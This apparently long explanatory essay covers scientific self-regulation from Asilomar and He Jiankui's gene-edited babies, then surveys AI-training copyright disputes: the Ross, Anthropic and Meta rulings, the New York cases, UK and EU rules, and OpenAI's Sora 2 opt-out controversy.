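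Whether the pause was a mistake is a separate question, because Berg's committee had almost no data in 1974. Watson's remark about measurement can support either side. If nobody can measure a risk, it may be zero, but scientists who go ahead are gambling with other people's health. The committee chose to stop briefly and find out how large the risk was, and the rules it helped create became looser when the findings were reassuring. The best criticism is that finding out took too long. NIH issued strict guidelines in 1976, and the specialists did not meet at Falmouth until a year later.

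The pause's effect on public trust is harder to judge. Congress never passed a law regulating the research, which many scientists counted as a victory. But Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that people took the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire." A Somerville alderman asked the Genetics Institute how residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the experts five years earlier. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that scientific self-regulation won public acquiescence in the short run but led to "reactive distrust" in the long run.

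Events in Cambridge seem to support part of Hurlbut's argument. Residents protested after the scientists had regulated themselves, and the anger faded after a board of outsiders had questioned the scientists and the city had passed its own law. No citizen came to oppose Biogen when it applied to expand in 1982. By then the company was also promising jobs and taxes, and even Vellucci had changed his mind, so the board was not the only reason the opposition faded.

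The scientists at Asilomar were judging their own work, as Roy Curtiss, a biologist who took part, acknowledged to Michigan Public. They also set the agenda. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who found that the organisers focused "on the means, not the ends" and excluded possible abuses of the research and ethical issues, including genetic changes to people.

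Biological weapons were the most serious omission. A treaty banning them was about to come into force, and the participants treated the subject as settled. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to Cobb. A debate would hardly have stopped the programme, but it might have made other scientists less confident that safe laboratories were all the public needed.

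They did not discuss money either. Cobb reports that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. The inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the letter. A pause would, if anything, have delayed their profits, so the patent is poor evidence that the letter was insincere. But people deciding whether to trust scientists to regulate themselves had good reason to want to know about it.

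### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

Asilomar left out human genetics, among other subjects, and the rules that scientists later proposed for it failed badly in 2018. Those rules concerned germline editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

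He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, edited human embryos and used them to start pregnancies anyway. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born. A third child followed in 2019. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells.

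He argued that editing would protect the girls from a disease that had brought their family suffering and stigma. He also cited a 2017 report from the US National Academies, which had accepted that trials might one day be allowable under strict conditions. The scientists' norm left room for interpretation because it named conditions without saying who would decide when they had been met. But He's experiment did not come close to meeting them. Fertility clinics can already wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on HIV, so editing exposed the embryos to risk for very little benefit.

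The editing also went wrong. Neither twin has the natural *CCR5* variant that protects some people from HIV, and one of them kept a working copy of the gene, so she probably gained no real protection. The editing tool can cut DNA in the wrong place, and it can change some cells of an embryo and miss others, which makes tests on a few cells unreliable. People without a working *CCR5* gene also seem to be more vulnerable to severe illness from West Nile virus. He has said that the girls are healthy, but his word is weak evidence. The girls could not consent to the changes, which nobody can reverse and which they may pass on to their own children.

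In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he had forged ethical approval documents. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Chinese rules from 2003 had forbidden researchers to implant edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a general offence. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

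The biologists of 1974 had no way to punish anyone either. But few laboratories could splice genes then, most of the scientists knew one another, and many depended on the same funder. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and widely available, and He Jiankui worked in secret with money he had raised himself. Other scientists condemned him, and a court imprisoned him, only after the twins had been born.

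## Training AI on copyrighted text

A company that trains an AI model on books or articles copies them in full, usually without asking the owners, and then relies on fair use, as Google did when it scanned library books. American judges have ruled both ways. Ross Intelligence, which had copied notes from a legal database, lost its appeal in September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, won on training in June 2025 but then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. Meta, the owner of Facebook, won a similar case two days after the Anthropic ruling, though the judge thought many other developers should lose. The largest group of lawsuits, against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, is in New York.

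### Where the copying happens

Developers train a large language model by gathering a huge collection of text, splitting it into tokens (words or parts of words) and having the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. The finished model consists of these weights and contains no text files, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, especially ones that appeared many times.

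A copyright claim can arise when a developer obtains text, whether by crawling the web, buying books, paying for a licence or downloading pirated files. It can also arise when the developer copies the text again during training, or when the model later produces passages that match or closely imitate a work. A company can act lawfully at one of these stages and unlawfully at another, and judges disagree about whether to assess the stages separately.

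The Google Books ruling helps developers most with training, because the appeals court accepted that copying whole books can be fair use when the purpose is something other than reading them. It helps less with how developers obtain books and what their models output, because Google borrowed its books from libraries that had bought them and let users read only a few lines.

### Ross Intelligence

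Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer. They wanted to build a search engine that would answer a legal question in plain English with passages from court opinions. The opinions are public, and Ross had about ten million of them, but it still needed examples to teach its software which passages answered which questions. Westlaw's editors had already done much of that work by writing headnotes, short statements of each legal point in an opinion, and linking each one to the passage it comes from.

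Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says it refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross then got the material through a contractor, LegalEase Solutions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how:

1. Writers at LegalEase and a subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame legal questions.
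2. Under each question they placed four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. They wrote about 25,000 of these memos, which became the data that taught Ross's software to match questions with passages.

Ross therefore took the editors' wording and, in many cases, their judgement about which passage best expressed a point. Its customers saw neither, because the search engine showed them only text from public opinions.

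The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind about the case. In 2023 he left fair use for a jury to decide, but in February 2025 he ruled against Ross without a trial, writing in his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that "Wisdom does not always find me". Ross could hardly have predicted in 2015 how a court would rule if the judge himself could not predict it in 2023. Bibas then let Ross appeal, before the rest of the case had finished, on whether the headnotes qualified for copyright and whether the copying was fair.

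At the hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). Judge Montgomery-Reeves disagreed, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". On 29 September, she held that the headnotes were original and that the copying was not fair use.

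She found the headnotes original, with the "creative spark" that copyright requires. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that this part of the ruling ignores the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words if there are only a few ways to express the idea. There are not many accurate ways to state a narrow point of law, so the objection has some force. But the ruling covers only 2,243 headnotes, which Bibas selected from 2,830 that Ross's own expert had identified. He kept those where the memo question closely matched the headnote and differed clearly from the opinion, so in those cases at least, the judge who wrote the opinion and the Westlaw editor had put the same point in different words.

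Fair use depended mainly on the purpose of the copying. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross had used them only in training. According to Brinsa, Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this might be a slight difference, but both companies used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. She called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Google's book search could lead readers to buy the books it had copied, while Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched.

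Ross also relied on cases in which courts had allowed companies to copy software when they had no other way to make their own programs work with it. But Ross could have written its questions from the public opinions it already had, and using the headnotes was only quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", Montgomery-Reeves wrote. Many developers who copy text can make a stronger case for necessity than Ross could, since no free substitute exists for most modern novels or newspaper articles.

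ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the court that it had used only about 21,000 of more than 28 million headnotes, or 0.076%. This argument also failed, because each headnote is a complete work and ROSS had not needed any of them.

Montgomery-Reeves wrote in a footnote that if good faith still matters to fair use, Ross's conduct counted against it. One person had tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after hearing that this would break Westlaw's terms. An employee had asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and another had used a student account without revealing that he worked for a competitor.

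Ross's best argument was that nobody could read a headnote by using its product. In the Google Books case, Judge Leval had mainly considered how much of the copied text reached the public, and Ross's product showed the public none. Lawyers who switched to Ross wanted a cheaper way to search court opinions, which nobody owns. Ross took Westlaw's customers by offering a rival service, which copyright does not normally prevent. The counterargument is that Ross built its service with Westlaw's own writing, after Westlaw had refused to sell it for that purpose.

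Reports differ on whether the appeals court also relied on the market for licences. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported a holding that training is not fair use if owners are selling training licences or starting to. That goes well beyond the court's own summary, which relies on the direct competition and the similar purpose. Brinsa's longer account of the reasoning on market harm also concerns the rival product. Bibas did make the licensing point in his 2025 ruling, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Mills may have attributed the trial judge's view to the appeals court. The difference matters a great deal to other developers, because few of them compete with a book or article as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw,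 but nearly all of them use text that somebody might have licensed.

The ruling also concerned a system that did not generate text, and the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case. Copyright lawyers still expect other courts to test its reasoning on generative AI almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states the rights holders' view in its title. That worry is reasonable for a company that trains on news to sell news summaries, but less so for a general chatbot, which people use for programming, translation and thousands of other purposes that the copied books never served.

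### Anthropic and the pirated library

From 2021 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. In 2024 it also began buying printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the pirated and purchased copies together in a permanent digital library and used books from it to train Claude. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in 2024.

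On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, gave a different answer for each use:

- Training was fair. Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative", because the model learned from the books in order to write something different. The authors had not claimed that Claude's answers copied their work, and Alsup said that such a claim would make a different case.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed.
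- Building a library out of pirated copies was not fair. Anthropic kept the files even when it had decided not to train on them, so Alsup refused to treat the downloads as a mere step in training.

JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises Judge Alsup's ruling as permission to train on legally purchased books. A cautious company could sensibly follow that rule, but Alsup distinguished between using books for training and keeping a library of pirated books.

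The authors also complained that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, since some of them will grow up to write competing books. In his view, copyright protects authors from copies of their work, not from competition.

Anthropic had won on the question that mattered most to its industry, but it still faced a trial over the pirated copies. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from two of the pirate sites. Anthropic told the appeals court that the potential damages put it under inordinate pressure to settle before it could test its defence. It agreed to settle that summer, a few months before the trial was due to start.

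Under the deal, Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 books it took from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror and destroys the pirated files, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reported. Seven million files became 482,460 works partly because many were duplicates, and partly because the class included only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. If Anthropic had lost at trial, statutory damages for that number of works could have come to any of these sums:

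| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | About $362 million |
| About $3,000 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | About $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | About $72 billion |

The settlement pays about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, made the comparison with the maximum in December 2025, when he and five other writers stayed out of the deal and sued six AI companies. But Sprigman found that most statutory awards are far below the maximum. For a class with hundreds of thousands of members, $3,000 each without the risk of a trial was a good result. Google's rejected 2008 settlement offered authors a minimum of $60 a book.

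After Alsup retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case. She hesitated for months and pressed the authors' lawyers for a clearer account of their fees, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. She gave final approval on 20 July 2026, overruling objections that the payout was too small, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) granted only part of the fees the lawyers had requested. She said the deal gives authors and publishers "meaningful relief" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic is paying in four instalments, starting with $300 million in October 2025 and ending in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

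Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%, by the time the lawyers asked for approval. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that some estimates put average participation in class actions below 10%. The settlement also avoided what had troubled Judge Chin about Google's. It pays for past copying, covers no claims about what Claude writes, and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. An owner who never heard of it loses a claim for past damages but does not unknowingly license future use of their work.

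Pirating the books cost Anthropic more than buying and scanning them would have. At $30 each, all 482,460 would have cost about $14.5 million. Scanning them at the $16 a book that Nagaraj and Reimers estimated for Google would have added less than $8 million. Even for all seven million files, the total at the same prices would have been about $320 million. Buying and scanning would have been slower, and when Anthropic started downloading, no court had said that it could train on scanned books either. But the company could have faced the uncertain legal question about training without also having to defend the piracy, where its case was much weaker.

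Anthropic could afford to pay for its mistake. The settlement was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company in September 2025, the month the amount became public. But Ross closed because of the cost of its lawsuit, years before any court ruled against it.

### Why Meta won

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had also downloaded their books from pirate libraries. On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court as Alsup, gave Meta summary judgment on the training claim. Some later accounts list Meta among the companies that lost, perhaps because Chhabria spent much of his opinion explaining how it could have lost.

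The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but tests had never made it reproduce more than about 50 words. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria, like Alsup, rejected this second argument as circular, because any copier could in theory have paid a fee for the copying in dispute.

Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a much stronger argument, now called market dilution. A model trained on millions of books can cheaply produce vast numbers of new ones, which may crowd out human authors even if no sentence matches theirs. He expected the harm to vary. Machine-written fiction would probably not reduce a famous novelist's sales much, but it could keep a new novelist from getting noticed. He criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because he thought teaching children to write was nothing like giving one person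 the means to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time.

The authors had offered no real evidence of dilution, so Chhabria ruled for Meta. He added that the ruling bound only those thirteen authors, and that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while downloading them through a file-sharing method that can send pieces of a file as well as receive them.

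| Issue | Alsup, on Anthropic | Chhabria, on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
| Pirated copies | A separate wrong if the company keeps them in a library | Part of the training, which was the purpose of the download |
| Competing works that a model writes | Not a harm that copyright recognises | Often the decisive harm, if authors prove it |
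| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count | Do not count |
| Result | Training fair, pirated library not | Meta wins on the evidence offered |

Two judges in the same court disagreed within two days about both piracy and competition. Anthropic might have avoided its $1.5 billion settlement if Chhabria had heard its case, and Meta might have faced a piracy trial if its case had gone to Alsup.

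Dilution is a new theory, and Chhabria admitted that no earlier case had applied it to anything like a language model. Its critics point out that courts have normally counted only harm from copies or close substitutes. If competition from original works counted, a novelist who learned from thrillers would harm the thriller market too. Chhabria answered that the scale is different, because no human reader can produce thousands of novels in a week. The four factors do not specify which kind of competition matters, so appeals judges could accept either view.

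### What staff wrote about the risk

Lawsuits gave the public an unusual look at how both companies decided. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought books from the start but downloaded pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". As the company grew, it became "not so gung ho" about pirated books "for legal reasons". In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book scanning, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked a couple of large publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company bought and scanned printed books instead.

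In early 2023, Meta staff talked to publishers about licensing books for AI training and discussed spending as much as $100 million. They found that many publishers did not own the right to license books for this purpose, because the authors had kept it. After the question went up to "MZ", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's team got approval to use Library Genesis. Staff had warned that press coverage of a dataset they knew to be pirated could weaken the company's position with regulators. One engineer was uneasy about downloading the files on a company laptop. Another employee opposed all licensing, arguing that paying for even one book would undermine the fair use defence.

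While the law is unsettled, a developer that pays some copyright owners helps to prove that a market for training licenses exists, and the owners it has not paid can use those payments against it. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, which eases much of that worry, but Bibas did count them.

These messages show that staff saw a difference between training on books, which they thought they could defend, and taking the books from pirates, which embarrassed them. That difference cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. The messages don't prove that either company believed training was illegal, but evidence of this kind could persuade a jury that an infringement was wilful.

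### The New York cases and the Justice Department

The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Other newspapers and publishers followed. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges brought most of the cases together under Judge Sidney Stein in New York. He later dismissed Ziff Davis's claim about robots.txt.

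The New York plaintiffs have tried to supply the evidence that was missing in California. The *Times* filed 100 examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that such copying was a rare fault and that the newspaper had provoked it with misleading prompts. To find out how often it happens with ordinary users, the news publishers asked for records of conversations with ChatGPT. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with the users' identities removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The records may also show how many people ask ChatGPT for the news instead of visiting a newspaper's site, which would be direct evidence of lost readers.

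OpenAI also faces piracy claims. In 2022 it deleted two collections of books that authors say came from Library Genesis. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered it to disclose internal messages about why it deleted them, because a company that destroyed its copies for fear of a lawsuit would find it hard to claim that it had copied innocently.

Appeals from Stein's rulings go to the court that ruled for Google over book search and against the Internet Archive over lending. Developers will argue that training, like search, uses books for a purpose other than reading. Publishers will argue that a chatbot that gives people the substance of an article is closer to the Archive's lending. The Supreme Court made the publishers' argument easier in a 2023 case about one of Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. It held that a commercial use with substantially the same purpose as the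 original weighs against fair use, even if the new work looks different.

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department sided with AI developers in a statement supporting fair use. President Trump had already said in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from. Ross pointed the appeals court, which had not yet ruled, to the Justice Department's statement. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, as Law360 reported in *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost on 29 September.

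The department's opinion does not bind any court, and the Copyright Office disagrees with it. The office's May 2025 report found that some training would be fair use and some would not. It accepted market dilution as a possible harm. It also concluded that a company exceeds fair use if it uses vast amounts of copyrighted work commercially to produce competing content, especially if it got the works illegally.

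Plaintiffs have adapted their claims to the rulings. Carreyrou's lawsuit concentrates on piracy, where Alsup's reasoning favours authors. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and also claimed that it had circumvented technical protections. Ziff Davis could not sustain a claim of that type over robots.txt.

### Should developers have to pay?

In the Ross appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and Hollywood writers' unions filed a brief listing three kinds of market harm to rights holders: products that replace the original, the loss of an established market for training licences, and dilution. They argued that Alsup and Chhabria had both misapplied the Warhol decision. Their underlying complaint is that developers sell products whose quality depends on other people's writing, while the writers get nothing and have to compete with those products for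 work. Chhabria did not accept the claim that requiring payment would stop the technology. He wrote that the companies expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it, so if they need the books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

Developers have a good reply based on the purpose of copyright, which protects the particular words of a work and leaves its facts, ideas and style free for everyone to use. A model mostly extracts patterns of language and information about the world, and people have always been free to learn those from books without a licence. On this argument, copying a work for training is only a step towards a use that copyright was never meant to control, but a company should still pay when its model's output reproduces protected text.

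They also reply that it is impossible to get licences for everything. Meta found that many publishers could not sell it the rights. Millions of web pages have no identifiable owner, a problem Google also had with old books. Meta also argued that any single book contributes too little to a model to have a measurable price. An owner that competes with the developer can refuse, as Thomson Reuters did, so always requiring permission would let established companies decide who may compete with them. Large AI companies could afford licences for much of what they need, but small start-ups could not.

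The practical reply justifies using orphan works and anonymous web pages without permission, but it does not justify a company with billions of dollars taking a new novel from a pirate site when it could buy a copy, or refusing to pay news publishers that already sell licences. The argument from principle is stronger, and for models that rarely reproduce their sources, I think most courts will probably find it persuasive on training itself. But it does not solve the problem of dilution. If dilution turns out to be severe, authors could lose their income to products made from their books even though no single copy harmed them, and fair use allows only full liability or no payment at all.

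### What Britain and the European Union chose

Britain has no general fair use rule. Since 2014 its law has let people copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain therefore needs permission. In 2022 the government proposed to allow such copying for any purpose, then withdrew the plan after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 it proposed an exception for commercial training that let copyright owners opt out. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded, and only 3% of those who answered the government's survey supported that option. Ministers then backed away from it.

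Developers can avoid the strict British rule by training elsewhere. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the rest of the copyright claim. The judge found that the model did not store Getty's pictures, so bringing it into Britain was not importing an infringing copy.

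A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly opted out. For material online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine even if the owner opts out. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. The drafters meant this to apply to any model sold in Europe, so that companies could not avoid it by training elsewhere, the problem Getty had faced. Companies that sign a voluntary code also promise to obey robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

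This gives developers far more certainty than fair use does, but owners have to know how to refuse. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued the non-profit LAION for copying one of his pictures to build a dataset. The website that offered the picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use. A Hamburg appeals court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he had not shown that software available in 2021 could have understood a ban written in ordinary language. An opt-out also works only for future copying, and an author who objects after training cannot get the book's influence out of the model.

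The exception also has limits. A week after Getty's defeat, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would recite the lyrics of nine well-known songs in reply to simple requests. The court held that the model itself contained unlawful copies of the lyrics, and that permission to analyse a text does not cover memorising it.

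## OpenAI's Sora 2 and the switch from opt-out to opt-in

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written prompt into a short video with sound, along with an app for sharing the results. Users could put famous cartoon and film characters in their videos unless the copyright owners had opted out. Three days later OpenAI promised owners something close to an opt-in. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, and no court ruled on whether the videos infringed copyright.

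OpenAI's copyright position was weaker here than in the lawsuits over training. A developer can argue that the public never receives the works copied for training, as Google argued about its book scans, but Sora's users received videos of a recognisable SpongeBob.

### What OpenAI told Hollywood

OpenAI began notifying studios and talent agencies about a week before the launch, as Babu reported for Reuters on 29 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Copyright owners would have to ask explicitly for their characters to stay out of Sora, but recognisable public figures would not appear without their permission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the *Journal* that the company treated "likeness and copyright distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide. A likeness is a person's recognisable face or voice, which is protected in the United States mainly by state laws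 rather than copyright.

The agencies gave a different account of what they had heard about their clients. According to Lee and Masunaga's *Hollywood-AI battle heats up*, two people told the *Los Angeles Times* that actors would be included unless they opted out, but OpenAI denied this and said it had always meant to give public figures control. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* summarises a report in *The Hollywood Reporter*, in which agents said that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised some agencies an opt-in and others an opt-out. The agents were anonymous and had an interest in the dispute, but if even part of their account is right, OpenAI's warnings were confusing.

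Opting out was also hard work. *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI would not accept a single request covering everything a studio owned, so owners had to name individual characters or report individual violations. One agency executive described the tool for doing this as a slow form for reporting infringements, and said OpenAI had no staff dedicated to copyright safeguards at launch. A studio with thousands of characters had no equivalent of robots.txt for excluding them all at once, and an independent cartoonist whom OpenAI had not contacted would probably have learned of the policy from the news.

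### The first week

- **Tuesday 30 September.** OpenAI opened the app by invitation in the United States and Canada. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explained how people could control the use of their own faces but did not mention copyright.
- **Wednesday 1 October.** By now users had made Pikachu steal from a pharmacy and SpongeBob give a speech as Hitler, as described in 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus*. Another popular format showed characters in police bodycam footage.
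- **Friday 3 October.** OpenAI's head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, told NPR (2025) that the company would block characters when their owners asked. The same day Altman, in *Sora update #1*, went further. He promised owners more detailed control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of the revenue from videos of their characters. OpenAI also began blocking more characters.
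- **Monday 6 October.** The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action". Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent infringement. At a conference that day, OpenAI gave outside developers access to the model so that they could build it into their own products.

Altman wrote in his post that the changes would come "soon" and warned that some videos would slip through. After the new filters appeared, a reporter for TheWrap quickly made a video with a dancing Godzilla and another with *Star Wars* spacecraft (*OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI*). By November, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI was saying that its safeguards stopped people from generating well-known characters without the owners' consent. Such a filter helps Disney more than a little-known artist, whose characters OpenAI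 may not recognise and who may still have to find the copies and complain.

OpenAI could change its default quickly because it generated every video on its own computers, so one new filter applied to every user at once. It had no control over videos that people had downloaded and posted elsewhere. Sora put a watermark on downloads, but Altman acknowledged on 6 October that people were already finding ways to remove it.

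### Real people, living and dead

OpenAI had built an opt-in system for living people before the launch. To appear in videos, a user recorded a short clip of their face and voice, passed a check against impersonation and chose who could use the resulting likeness, which OpenAI called a "cameo". The user could withdraw permission at any time and remove any video containing it.

Despite this system, some people appeared in videos without having agreed to it. One early video showed a synthetic Michael Jackson taking a selfie with an image of the actor Bryan Cranston. Users also made videos of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams, who were dead and so could not record a cameo or refuse one. On 20 October MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI had issued new policies after complaints from studios, unions and agencies. The company also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give Americans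 legal control over digital copies of their voices and faces.

### Why owners refused to opt out

WME, a talent agency whose clients include Oprah Winfrey, responded by opting out all of its clients. Disney told OpenAI to exclude its characters, but said in its letter that it was "not required" to opt out to keep its rights. Warner Bros. Discovery said that copyright owners in general don't have to opt out to keep theirs. Charles Rivkin, who leads the Motion Picture Association, argued in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement on Sora was OpenAI's responsibility.

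The studios had a practical reason to insist on this. In *Field v. Google*, the judge treated an author who knew how to refuse and stayed silent as having given permission. A studio that accepted OpenAI's procedure might later have to explain why it had named some characters and left out others. Agents feared that even entering talks would permanently oblige them to notify OpenAI. Disney's letter avoided both problems by objecting to everything at once and denying that it was required to object.

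OpenAI knew who owned the characters that caused the uproar and had been talking to some of those owners just before the launch, so the usual defence of an opt-out, that there are too many owners to find, has little force for these characters. Fair use would probably protect some of the videos, such as genuine parodies, but Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, expected many to infringe. He warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that "OpenAI is opening itself up to quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

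OpenAI might have relied on the DMCA's safe harbour for online services, as the legal blog TechnoLlama suggested. But the safe harbour suits a site such as YouTube, which stores videos that other people made, whereas OpenAI's model generated the video of Pikachu itself from a sentence the user typed. OpenAI could reply that the user started the process, an argument that worked for Google's cached pages, but a judge might see a large difference between sending back a stored page and making a new video.

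Japan's intellectual property minister, Minoru Kiuchi, called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures". The government could only ask OpenAI to stop, because it had no legal basis for forcing the company to, according to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*. On 27 October CODA, a trade body for rights holders whose members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco, wrote to OpenAI that Japanese law generally requires prior permission and that there is "no system allowing one to avoid liability for infringement through subsequent objections" (CODA, 2025).

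Four days later eighteen Japanese publishers, game companies and cartoonists' representatives called for an opt-in, payment and openness about training data, and said they would sue if necessary. They were still describing Sora as an opt-out service four weeks after Altman's post. CODA had relied on press reports, so the publishers may have had old information, or they may not have trusted a promise with no date. The Japanese objection also went further than OpenAI's concession, because CODA wanted its members' works kept out of training, which filtering finished videos could not achieve.

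### The case for learning from release

Altman defended the launch mainly by arguing that society adapts to a technology only by using it. He said people ignore OpenAI's descriptions of what is coming and react only when it releases something. He argued that OpenAI would soon lose its lead in video and other companies would offer generators with none of its safeguards, but that until then it could teach the public that a realistic video may be fake. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) contains his fullest statement of this view. Altman also denied that OpenAI was moving fast and breaking things. He said the company had started conservatively and that most of the criticism from users was that Sora was too restrictive.

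OpenAI did learn things it could not easily have learned through private testing. Altman had expected people to either share their cameos with everyone or keep them private. Many wanted something in between, such as letting strangers use their face but not in political videos, and OpenAI added that option within a week. Altman was also surprised by how many people made videos only for a few friends.

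But OpenAI would still have learned all this if it had blocked famous characters from the first day. The owners' reaction was much easier to predict. In June 2025, Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney, an AI image generator, over their characters, and Warner Bros. Discovery had followed in September. Altman said the reaction was a surprise because video affects rights holders differently from still images, but owners had already sued Midjourney over images. A critic quoted by Fortune thought much of the harm was "foreseeable".

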